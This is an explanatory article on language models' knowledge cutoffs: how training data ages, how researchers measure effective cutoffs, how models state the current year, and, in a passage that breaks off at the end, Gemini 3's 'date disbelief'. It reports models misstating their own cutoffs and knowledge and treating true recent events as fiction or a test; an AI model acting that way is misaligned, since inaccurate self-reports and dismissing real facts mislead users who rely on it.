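# Knowledge cutoffs and language models' outdated picture of the world

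## What a knowledge cutoff is and why models are used long after it

A knowledge cutoff is the date on which a language model's training text ends, according to its developer. A language model, the kind of program behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns about the world from documents its developer collected up to a certain date, and those documents contain nothing about later elections, appointments, prices or discoveries. People keep using the model for months or years afterward, and the answers it gives from its training alone describe the world as it was at the cutoff or somewhat earlier.

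The time between a model's cutoff and its use is its knowledge lag. In December 2026, the lag is about six months for the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and well over a year for older models still on the price lists. Readers can't detect the lag from the wording of an answer, because a model names a minister who resigned last spring as fluently as it names the capital of France.

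### How a model comes to hold facts

Language models are trained on text. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, all of it deduplicated and filtered. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) at each point in a document. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. If thousands of documents follow the words "the governor of Pennsylvania" with the same name, the model comes to assign that name a higher probability.

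This procedure does not attach a date to the name. News stories from 2015 and 2022 adjust the same numbers, and the model can learn when something was true only from the dates and tenses in the surrounding text.

A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. The model can pick up some newer facts at this stage, but it mainly learns how to answer, how much to say, and when to decline. The developer then tests and releases the model, and its weights usually stay the same from then on. According to the late 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. Telling the model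 about yesterday's election therefore doesn't update its weights, so they can't carry the news into the next user's conversation.

A model's stored knowledge is what it can recall from its weights alone. Its context is the text it receives when it is used, including the product builder's standing instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents, and search results if the product fetches them. Context can include text written the same day, and it can be long. Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, accepts a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words by the estimate in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. But a person or program has to put the right document there. If a user pastes in the current list of cabinet members and asks who the finance minister is, the model can read the answer from the list. With nothing attached, it has to answer from stored knowledge,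 so the cutoff matters.

### When a fact expires

The question "Who governs Pennsylvania?" has no definite answer until someone fixes a date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, build this into their definition of a fact. For them a fact is an entity together with a relation, such as Pennsylvania and "head of government", and it has a sequence of holders, each with a start date and an end date. Write A(t) for the correct answer at time t. Then A(t) is the holder whose term had begun by t and had not yet ended; on the day of a handover, the newcomer counts. For a model with cutoff c, a fact has drifted by the present moment n if

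A(c) ≠ A(n).

Whether a fact has drifted depends on the model's cutoff as well as on the fact. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has training text up to September 2022, when Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania. Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023, so by 2024 this fact had drifted for Llama 2. It had not drifted for a model with a cutoff in the summer of 2023, because Shapiro was already in office when that model's training text ended.

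The correct answer to the question about 2024 is "Shapiro." Llama 2 answered "Wolf," which is stale recall, an answer that used to be correct. Naming someone who never governed the state would be confabulation, an answer that was never correct. Elbadry and colleagues also report a real case of confabulation. Asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama 2 named Bilić, but the coach was Jelavić, and no Bilić appears in the club's recorded sequence of coaches.

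Stale recall can produce an answer that was already out of date at the cutoff. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 answered Thomas Tuchel, but the coach was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, almost two years before the model's training text ended in September 2022, and two successors had taken the job in between. The researchers therefore label the Wolf and Tuchel answers differently, according to whether the name was still right at the cutoff. The broader sense of stale recall covers both.

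Stale recall and confabulation both give the user a wrong name, but they have different causes and probably different remedies. In the Pennsylvania case, the model had learned something that was once true, and a more recent document would correct it. In the Lokomotiva case, it may never have learned who the club's coaches were, in which case newer training text would help only if it included enough about a small Croatian club. Elbadry and colleagues criticize existing error-detection methods for treating both as fabrication.

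Their sorting has its own weakness, though. It compares the model's output with the holders recorded in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, as it stood on 27 April 2026, so a blind guess that happens to name a former coach counts as stale recall. The 3,511 questions also cover only heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies, roles the researchers chose partly because the holders change often. This makes the questions useful for studying drift but a poor basis for estimating how often models are out of date in general.

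The cutoff doesn't cause every outdated answer. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered Toshiba, but the owner was Sharp. The ownership had changed well before the model's September 2022 cutoff, so the newer answer was available when the training text was collected.

The definition also has an odd consequence when an office returns to an earlier holder. Donald Trump was president of the United States in mid-2020 and again in 2025, so for a model with a mid-2020 cutoff, the fact "president of the United States" had not drifted in 2025. The model would have answered correctly without any information about the four years in between. The definition does not cover some of the information a model lacks. A company founded after the cutoff had no chief executive at the cutoff, so there is no old answer to compare with the new one.

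### The two dates Anthropic publishes

Most developers state a single cutoff, but Anthropic distinguishes two. The training data cutoff is the latest date the training text covers, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge most complete and dependable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the example in Anthropic's footnote, these dates are July 2025 and January 2025. The training text covers the six months in between, but Anthropic considers the model's knowledge of that period less dependable. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it shows real knowledge of a particular subject, can differ from both.

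The practice of listing both dates grew out of a footnote in Anthropic's *Models overview*. In September 2025 the page had one row of dates, with a note that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained on text through November 2024 but had a knowledge cutoff at the end of October 2024. By October 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gave each date its own row. On the company's 2026 pages, the two dates are often the same: January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The newer models may have learned more from the last months of their text, or Anthropic may now set the knowledge cutoff differently. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, because the definition sets no threshold of accuracy.

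Anthropic's pages use "knowledge cutoff" for two different dates, both of them correct. In its comparison of September 2026, the column with that heading gives the reliable date, which is February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A help page from June, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, uses the phrase for the end of the training text, which is July 2025 for the same model.

### From cutoff to release

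Knowledge lag has two parts:

lag = (release date − cutoff) + (date of use − release date).

The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its use has two parts. The first runs from the cutoff to the model's release, while the developer finishes training and testing it. The second begins at release and grows every day.

The table gives the first part for twelve models. For the older Claude models, the release month is taken from the snapshot date in the model's identifier, which can be slightly earlier than the release date. Haiku 4.5's identifier, for example, is dated 1 October 2025, but Anthropic gives its release date as 15 October. Both dates for Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, and those for Fable 5.2 come from the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cutoff for GPT-6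 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for software developers, and the release date is the publication date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One cutoff, for GPT-6.2 Astra, is second-hand. It comes from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's pages.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Separate reliable date | Released | Months from cutoff to release | Months from reliable date to release |
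|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Sep 2021 | – | Mar 2023 | 18 | – |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Sep 2022 | – | Jul 2023 | 10 | – |
| Claude Haiku 3 (Anthropic) | Aug 2023 | – | Mar 2024 | 7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | Nov 2024 | Oct 2024 | Feb 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Sep 2024 | – | Aug 2025 | 11 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Jul 2025 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | 2 | 8 |
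| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Jul 2025 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Jan 2026 | same | Jun 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Jun 2026 | same | Sep 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | – | Sep 2026 | 5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Jun 2026 | – | Nov 2026 | 5 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | May 2026 | – | Nov 2026 | 6 | – |

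The gaps are differences between calendar months, ignoring days, so each can be off by most of a month. For example, GPT-6 Astra's five-month gap is actually four months and four days, from 30 April to 3 September.

No model in the table from 2024 or later comes near GPT-4's gap of a year and a half between cutoff and release, but the improvement has been less steady than the two ends of the table suggest. GPT-5 came out with a gap of eleven months in the same summer that Anthropic was preparing Sonnet 4.5, which had a gap of two months counted from the end of its training text, or eight counted from its reliable cutoff date. The 2026 Claude models have shorter gaps than those of late 2025 when counted from the reliable date, but if anything slightly longer ones when counted from the end of the training text.

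A higher version number does not guarantee much newer knowledge. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were released ten weeks apart but have the same cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but its cutoff is only 18 days later. The newer model was therefore released 183 days after its cutoff, compared with 126 days for GPT-6 Astra. Its training text ends before GPT-6 Astra was released.

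### From release to use

For most of a model's working life, the second part of the lag is larger. Fable 5 had a gap of five months at its release on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic promises to keep it until at least 9 June 2027, when the lag will be 17 months. If people use the model evenly over that year, the average lag will be about 11 months, more than twice the five months in the table.

Developers do not always replace models quickly, especially the small, cheap ones that businesses use for bulk work. Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's current small model for about a year, until Haiku 5.5 replaced it in October 2026. By then, Haiku 4.5's newest training text was 15 months old and its reliable knowledge was 20 months old. In September 2026, Anthropic's customers could choose between Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge cutoffs were 16 months apart.

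There are also good reasons to stay with an old model when a newer one is available. A company that has built a product on a model has tested its instructions against that model's behavior, and switching models can break them. Anthropic recommends that products in service name an exact version instead of an alias that moves to the newest one, and OpenAI offers snapshots that let customers lock in a version so that its behavior stays the same. But the model's stored knowledge becomes more outdated the longer that version is used. In November 2026 Anthropic advised customers to default to the latest models where possible, yet its price list still included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose training text ends in March 2025.

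Some models stay in use far longer. Anthropic's June 2026 help page lists Claude Opus 3 alongside Fable 5, although Opus 3's training text ends in August 2023, 34 months earlier. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't control when people stop using it. Meta released Llama 2 this way, so anyone with a copy can keep running it. When Elbadry and colleagues compared Llama 2's answers with the state of the world in April 2026, its training text had ended 43 months earlier.

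## Why a model's real cutoff differs from the stated one

Meta gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3.3 70B. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on dated news events, and its scores dropped for events from February 2023 onward and again for those from September 2023 onward. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on American share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions, and its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021. Llama 3.3 therefore has different effective cutoffs for different subjects, all earlier than the date Meta states.

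This gap arises partly because the training text contains more old material than its end date suggests, and partly because a model that declines to answer a question gets the same score as one that lacks the fact.

### Old copies in new crawls

Developers take much of their training text from web crawls, especially those of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly downloads a large sample of the web and publishes it. A crawl's date is when the pages were downloaded, but many of the pages are much older. If a website copied a Wikipedia article in 2017 and never updated the copy, a 2023 crawl picks up the 2017 text.

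Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out how to detect such old text from the model alone. They define the effective cutoff separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. They measure the match by perplexity. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A lower value means that the model predicts the text better, usually because it saw that text or something very close to it in training.

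The researchers took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of each version through a model, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J are three model families trained only on the Pile, an open collection of text from 2020. As expected, their perplexity is lowest around March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia copy, which has triple weight in the collection.

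The measured dates were much earlier for models that relied more on web crawls. RedPajama's training text includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model's perplexity is lowest for versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. FalconRW's training text came from web crawls that ran to February 2023, with every page from Wikipedia's own site removed. The model still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

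Developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly. In the FalconRW dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers, which had all shifted by one. In the C4 dataset, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in line breaks. Some exact copies also survived, such as a text about Adam Sandler that appeared ten times in RedPajama's crawl data. Every old copy that gets through pulls the model toward an earlier date, and the newest version usually appears only once.

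Removing duplicates from the training data can also make a model's knowledge older. One version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra weight on the March 2020 Wikipedia. Its perplexity across text from different dates no longer had a sharp minimum, and the lowest point moved earlier.

Old copies probably explain some of Llama 2's strange answers, such as naming a Paris Saint-Germain coach who had left long before the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 2 also matches a much earlier version of Wikipedia than its cutoff suggests, though they couldn't check this against its training text, which Meta has not published. Perplexity is also indirect evidence, because it measures how well the model predicts a page's wording. A model trained on fifty old versions of a page and one new one may still give the new answer when asked.

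The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeats the measurement on five more models. Verb tense is another way to estimate the date.

### The last months before the cutoff

A crawl without any stale copies would still cover recent events thinly, because people keep writing about an event for years. If people write 100 pages about an event in its first month and ten each month after that, an event from two years before the cutoff has 330 pages in the training text, while one from the final month has at most 100. The real numbers vary a great deal, but the newest events always have the least time to accumulate text.

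Pęzik and colleagues built a set of news questions that can help look for this effect. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week. They wanted questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and rejected questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

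Every model received the same instruction to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each answer with the correct one and gave it 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

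To find the cutoff, the researchers put a model's scores in order of event date and looked for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. Their algorithm, PELT, divides the series into stretches so as to minimize

Σ C(stretch) + β · K.

C measures how badly a single level fits the scores in a stretch, K is the number of changepoints, and β is a penalty that stops the algorithm from adding a changepoint for every random dip. K does not have to be set in advance.

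xAI's Grok-4 comes close to the ideal case. Its average stayed at about 1.7 from the start of 2021 until late 2024, and the algorithm found changepoints on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. xAI's stated cutoff is November 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a single changepoint in September 2023, where the average falls from 0.72 to 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues list its stated cutoff as July 2024 and conclude that its reliable knowledge ends almost a year earlier. The yearly averages on their public leaderboard suggest a slower decline, from 0.79 for events of 2022 to 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. An algorithm that fits flat segments will turn a gradual decline like this into a sudden drop, so the September date is only a rough estimate.

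On the same leaderboard, to which Pęzik and colleagues have added some newer models, scores for the final months before the cutoff vary between models. GPT-5, with a stated cutoff of the end of September 2024, scored 1.86 on events of May 2024, 0.91 on those of July and 0.51 on those of September. Claude Opus 4.5, with a listed cutoff of August 2025, scored 1.5 on December 2024, 0.62 on February 2025 and zero on both June and August. Gemini 3 Pro, with a listed cutoff of January 2025, lost much less. It still scored 1.57 on November 2024 before dropping to 0.63 in December. Each month has only about 30 questions, so a single answer can move a monthly score by about 0.07, but the declines for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are far larger.

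Thin coverage would produce this pattern, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it as the cause. The developer may also have collected less text from those months, or trained the model to be more cautious about them.

### Training stages with data of different ages

Developers collect training text at different times. They may pretrain a model on one collection, continue training it on newer text, and then post-train it on material from another period, some of it written by older models with earlier cutoffs. A single stated date can't describe all of this. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra but also gives a later limit, 6 August 2026, for the collection of some of the training data.

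Pęzik and colleagues think the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 reflect such stages. The algorithm found two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. The average score was 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. The second drop fits Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. To explain the first, the researchers suggest that Anthropic initially trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer text.

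Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. Of the 35 models they tested, 13 have a changepoint between 12 and 26 February 2023, and these models come from nine companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same two weeks. A shared source of web text might have changed at that time, or the questions about events after February 2023 might be harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show no drop on these questions, so they can be answered, but they may concern events that only the largest models have learned about.

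Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions from before February 2023 and 46.8% of those between the two drops. If each refusal counts as zero, its average score on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods. The first drop therefore reflects an increase in refusals rather than a decline in the quality of its answers.

The detected date also depends on the size of the model. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 have the same stated cutoff, August 2024. The average score of the version with 27 billion parameters (another word for weights) drops from 1.11 to 0.88 in February 2023, then to 0.13 in May 2024. The version with 4 billion parameters has a single drop, from 0.36 to 0.14 in January 2024. The smaller model scored so low on news from every period that its cutoff is harder to locate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored close to zero throughout, and the algorithm found no cutoff for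 it.

### When a refusal hides knowledge

Developers train models to decline questions about events after the stated cutoff, because a refusal does less harm than an invented answer. This makes the real cutoff harder to measure, since a model may have learned about an event and still reply "I don't know", which scores 0 on the scale from 0 to 2.

It is hard to tell whether GPT-4o's knowledge ends at its stated cutoff or the model has learned to refuse questions about anything later. Its scores collapsed at the end of October 2023, the cutoff OpenAI states, and from then on it declined 99% of the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, also observed that GPT-4o denies knowing about any event from November 2023 onward. They warn that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommend using the release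 date as the safe limit.

Pęzik and colleagues recorded refusals for this reason. After the last drop, Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, Grok-4 77%, the larger Gemma 46%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the smaller Gemma 13%. Low refusal rates are bad for users. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, attempted about two thirds of the questions after its drop and got most of those wrong.

A model can answer many more questions correctly when it isn't allowed to refuse. Li and colleagues asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial news from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to pick one of the four options. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, it chose that for 96.4% of the questions and answered only 3.5% of all questions correctly. It was almost always right on the few questions it did answer.

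Some of the 53.8% is luck, since random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. If Astra guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, it had learned about 38% of the answers, roughly eleven times as many as it gave when it could decline. A test that invites refusals, as the news questions do, can therefore miss most of what a cautious model has learned.

### Asking the model for its own cutoff

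The easiest way to look for a model's cutoff is to ask the model. The table compares the answers Pęzik and colleagues received with the cutoffs they detected and the developer-stated cutoffs they list.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Drops detected | Cutoff the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Apr 2024 |
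| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | Dec 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | – | Feb 2023, Jul 2024 | Dec 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | – | Feb 2023, Jul 2024 | Nov 2024 |

Most models that give the wrong cutoff for themselves give a date that is too early. Grok-4 is off by about a year, and GPT-OSS-120B by two or three years, depending on whether the comparison is with the detected date or the stated one. The two Mistral models have the same drops, but their answers are eleven months apart.

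A model can only learn its cutoff from text that mentions it, but its pretraining text was written before the model existed and says a great deal about earlier assistants. In 2025, GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, probably because that was the cutoff of the models behind the early ChatGPT. A model could also place its cutoff too early because its training text has little coverage of the last months before the cutoff.

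A model's answer isn't independent evidence of its real cutoff either, even when it matches the stated date. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o give exactly the date their developers state, most likely because the developers taught it to them in post-training. Llama 3.3 repeats Meta's date even though its scores on both the news and the financial questions drop before then.

Asking a model whether it knows a particular fact works little better. Qian and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy and had them mark each answer as known or guessed. Llama 3.3 kept marking answers as known for facts dated up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 instead understated its knowledge. It answered 76% of the harder questions correctly but marked only 38% of the facts as known, and it was right on 61% of those it marked as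 guesses, where guessing would give about 27%. For instance, it picked Intel's exact closing price for January 2021 and marked the answer as a guess.

### The cutoffs of 2026 models

As of August 2026, the newest model on the news benchmark's leaderboard was Mistral Large from December 2025, and the benchmark's questions ended in October 2025. The questions therefore can't locate the cutoff of a model like Claude Fable 5, whose training text runs to January 2026.

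Li and colleagues test models with 9,000 financial questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the American market. Models must choose one of four options, so refusals don't affect the result. The researchers then fit a curve that stays level, falls in a straight line and levels off again. This shape fits a gradual decline better than a sudden step would, and gradual declines are common, including in medical knowledge. They report the month when the curve reaches its lower level as the boundary.

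| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 16 Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Feb 2025 (reliable), Jul 2025 (training text) | Feb 2025 |

These dates are much closer to the developers' stated cutoffs than the earlier results were. Anthropic's and Google's stated cutoffs match the boundary exactly, and OpenAI's are two to four months earlier. But the boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy, when little recent knowledge is left. Haiku 5.5's accuracy begins to drop in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's begins to drop in November 2025, so its stated cutoff of February 2026 is in the middle of the decline.

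Harder questions in the later months can't account for most of the decline in the OpenAI models. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to older models whose training had ended before any of the events. Between the first and last four months of the test period, the older models' accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 50. The match for Haiku 4.5 is less certain. Its accuracy before the drop was only 37%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and fewer than half of the repeat analyses on random resamples of the questions gave February 2025 again.

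The boundary also varies by subject and language. Haiku 5.5's boundary is March 2026 for questions about market movements and June for questions about industries and supply chains. GPT-5.6 Sol's is March 2026 for the English questions and June for the Chinese ones, although the model answers the English ones more accurately overall. The questions in each language cover only one market, so the test can't separate the effect of language from that of country.

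Anyone who needs a precise cutoff for a particular task therefore has to measure it on that task. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) describes a procedure that needs only ordinary paid access to a model. A full test of a mid-priced commercial model cost between $19 and $30.

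## How models judge today's date and why some reject it

Because a language model has no clock, many products put today's date in its context. Without that date, the model has to rely on its weights, which hold more than one estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, an August 2026 paper from a Stanford University team, measures both the year that a model's verb tenses imply and the year it gives when asked. Telling a model the date usually corrects the year it gives but barely changes its verb tenses.

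### The year implied by verb tense

Most people would continue the words "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and the words "In 2060 there" with "will". Language models do the same, and the year at which they change over shows roughly where their training text places the present. The Stanford researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probabilities of five possible next words. The implied year is the first year y for which

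p(was or were | y) < p(is, are or will | y).

Present and future forms count together because "In 2025 there is" can go on to mention an election later that year. On average, the five words account for over 90% of the probability in every model tested.

The researchers tested this on 13 models that had only been pretrained. The implied year differed from the end of the training text by 0.85 years on average. Cheng and colleagues' method, which looks for the best-matching version of Wikipedia, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. For example, OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has pretraining text that ends in December 2023. It best matches Wikipedia from October 2018, but its verb tense changes at 2023. Adding a month to the prompt reduces the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and the estimate for the larger OLMo2-7B is then January 2029, five years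 too late.

Models learn the implied year in pretraining. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so the researchers could count how often each year appears with each tense and apply the same rule to the counts, without a language model. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, a large general web collection followed by a smaller selection of better text. Based on counts of the exact phrase, the implied year was 2020 in the first stage's data and 2024 in the second's. The models' implied year also moved, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. Post-training hardly changed it.

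A model's training text was written before its cutoff, when every later year was still in the future. A writer in 2023, for example, could report what happened in 2019 but could only predict, plan or invent what would happen in 2026.

In OLMo2-7B, the link between year and tense resembles a stored fact about the number. The researchers found that a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads, carries this information at the last token of the year. When they copied the value along this direction from a past year into a sentence about a future one, the verb changed tense. In some early layers, this worked over 90% of the time even when the value came from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789".

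The link depends on the year's digits appearing in the prompt. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models still favored the past tense, although those Games took place in 2026, more than two years after the models' training text ended.

### The year a model states

The researchers measured the stated year by averaging the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Pretrained OLMo 2 models gave no consistent answer. Their averages ranged from 2011 to 2016, and they assigned a probability of only about 4% to 6% to the year they named. The smaller model's answers at the end of pretraining had a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts.

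Fine-tuning on example answers changed this. Both models then answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of 50% to 60%, and 2023 was the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. To check whether the examples caused the answer, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, every prompt that produced a year produced 2021, and the probability fell to 19%. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted with them. A model trained on examples shifted by 200 years answered 2223.

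If a model learns from examples which year to state, that year is likely to be wrong from the first day of use, because developers have to collect the examples before they release the model. The Allen Institute released OLMo 2 in late 2024, so the public never used it in 2023.

Models' answers about recent events imply yet another date. A model can put the year at 2023 and still name the Olympic host from several Games ago. The researchers asked models about the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The pretrained models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and a made-up answer the other 15%. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the correct answer for their cutoff to 25%.

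### Changing one year and leaving the other

The easiest way to try to update a model's idea of the present without retraining it is to add a line to its system prompt. The researchers tested "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such a line during fine-tuning stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7%. Without that preparation, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

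The 1.7%, or six of the 351 years, makes the problem look worse than it would be in practice, because nobody needs a model to act as if it were 1911 or 2240. The implied year was always between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches are among those twelve years. A product usually needs to move the date by a year or two, and the line may work far more often for that.

Larger models did not reliably do better. With the date in their instructions, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the right year every time. The 27B model used verb tenses that fit that year in 53.3% of cases, the best result of any model, but the 9B model did so in only 1.1%.

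The researchers also tried three ways of changing the weights of OLMo2-1B. They fine-tuned it on examples with shifted years. They applied a knowledge-editing method, which changes weights directly to replace a single fact, to the sentence "The current year is". They also used a related method to rewrite many links between years and tenses at once. Each table cell gives the stated year, then the implied year.

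| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the verb tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
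| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and left the other year alone. Fine-tuning moved the stated year for every target, but the implied year matched the target exactly only for 2029. It was better at moving the implied year forward, which is the direction developers need, than back. The models aimed at 2041 and 2058 came within one and eight years of their targets, respectively, while all four aimed at the past stayed at 2020. But across the whole range of years, the tenses in the 2041 and 2058 models fitted the target worse than in any of the other six, so a model can change tense near the right year even when its overall pattern of tenses is muddled.

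Choosing a verb after three words is also a narrow test. A model that reasons at length could read the date in its instructions, work out that 2026 is the present and write accordingly, whatever verb it would have chosen without reasoning. The Stanford experiments do not show how often that happens. Experience with Google's Gemini models shows that such reasoning can go wrong.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

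A model shows date disbelief when it refuses to accept the real date or treats true recent events as fiction or a test. The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which launched on 18 November 2025, ten months after its listed cutoff (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*).

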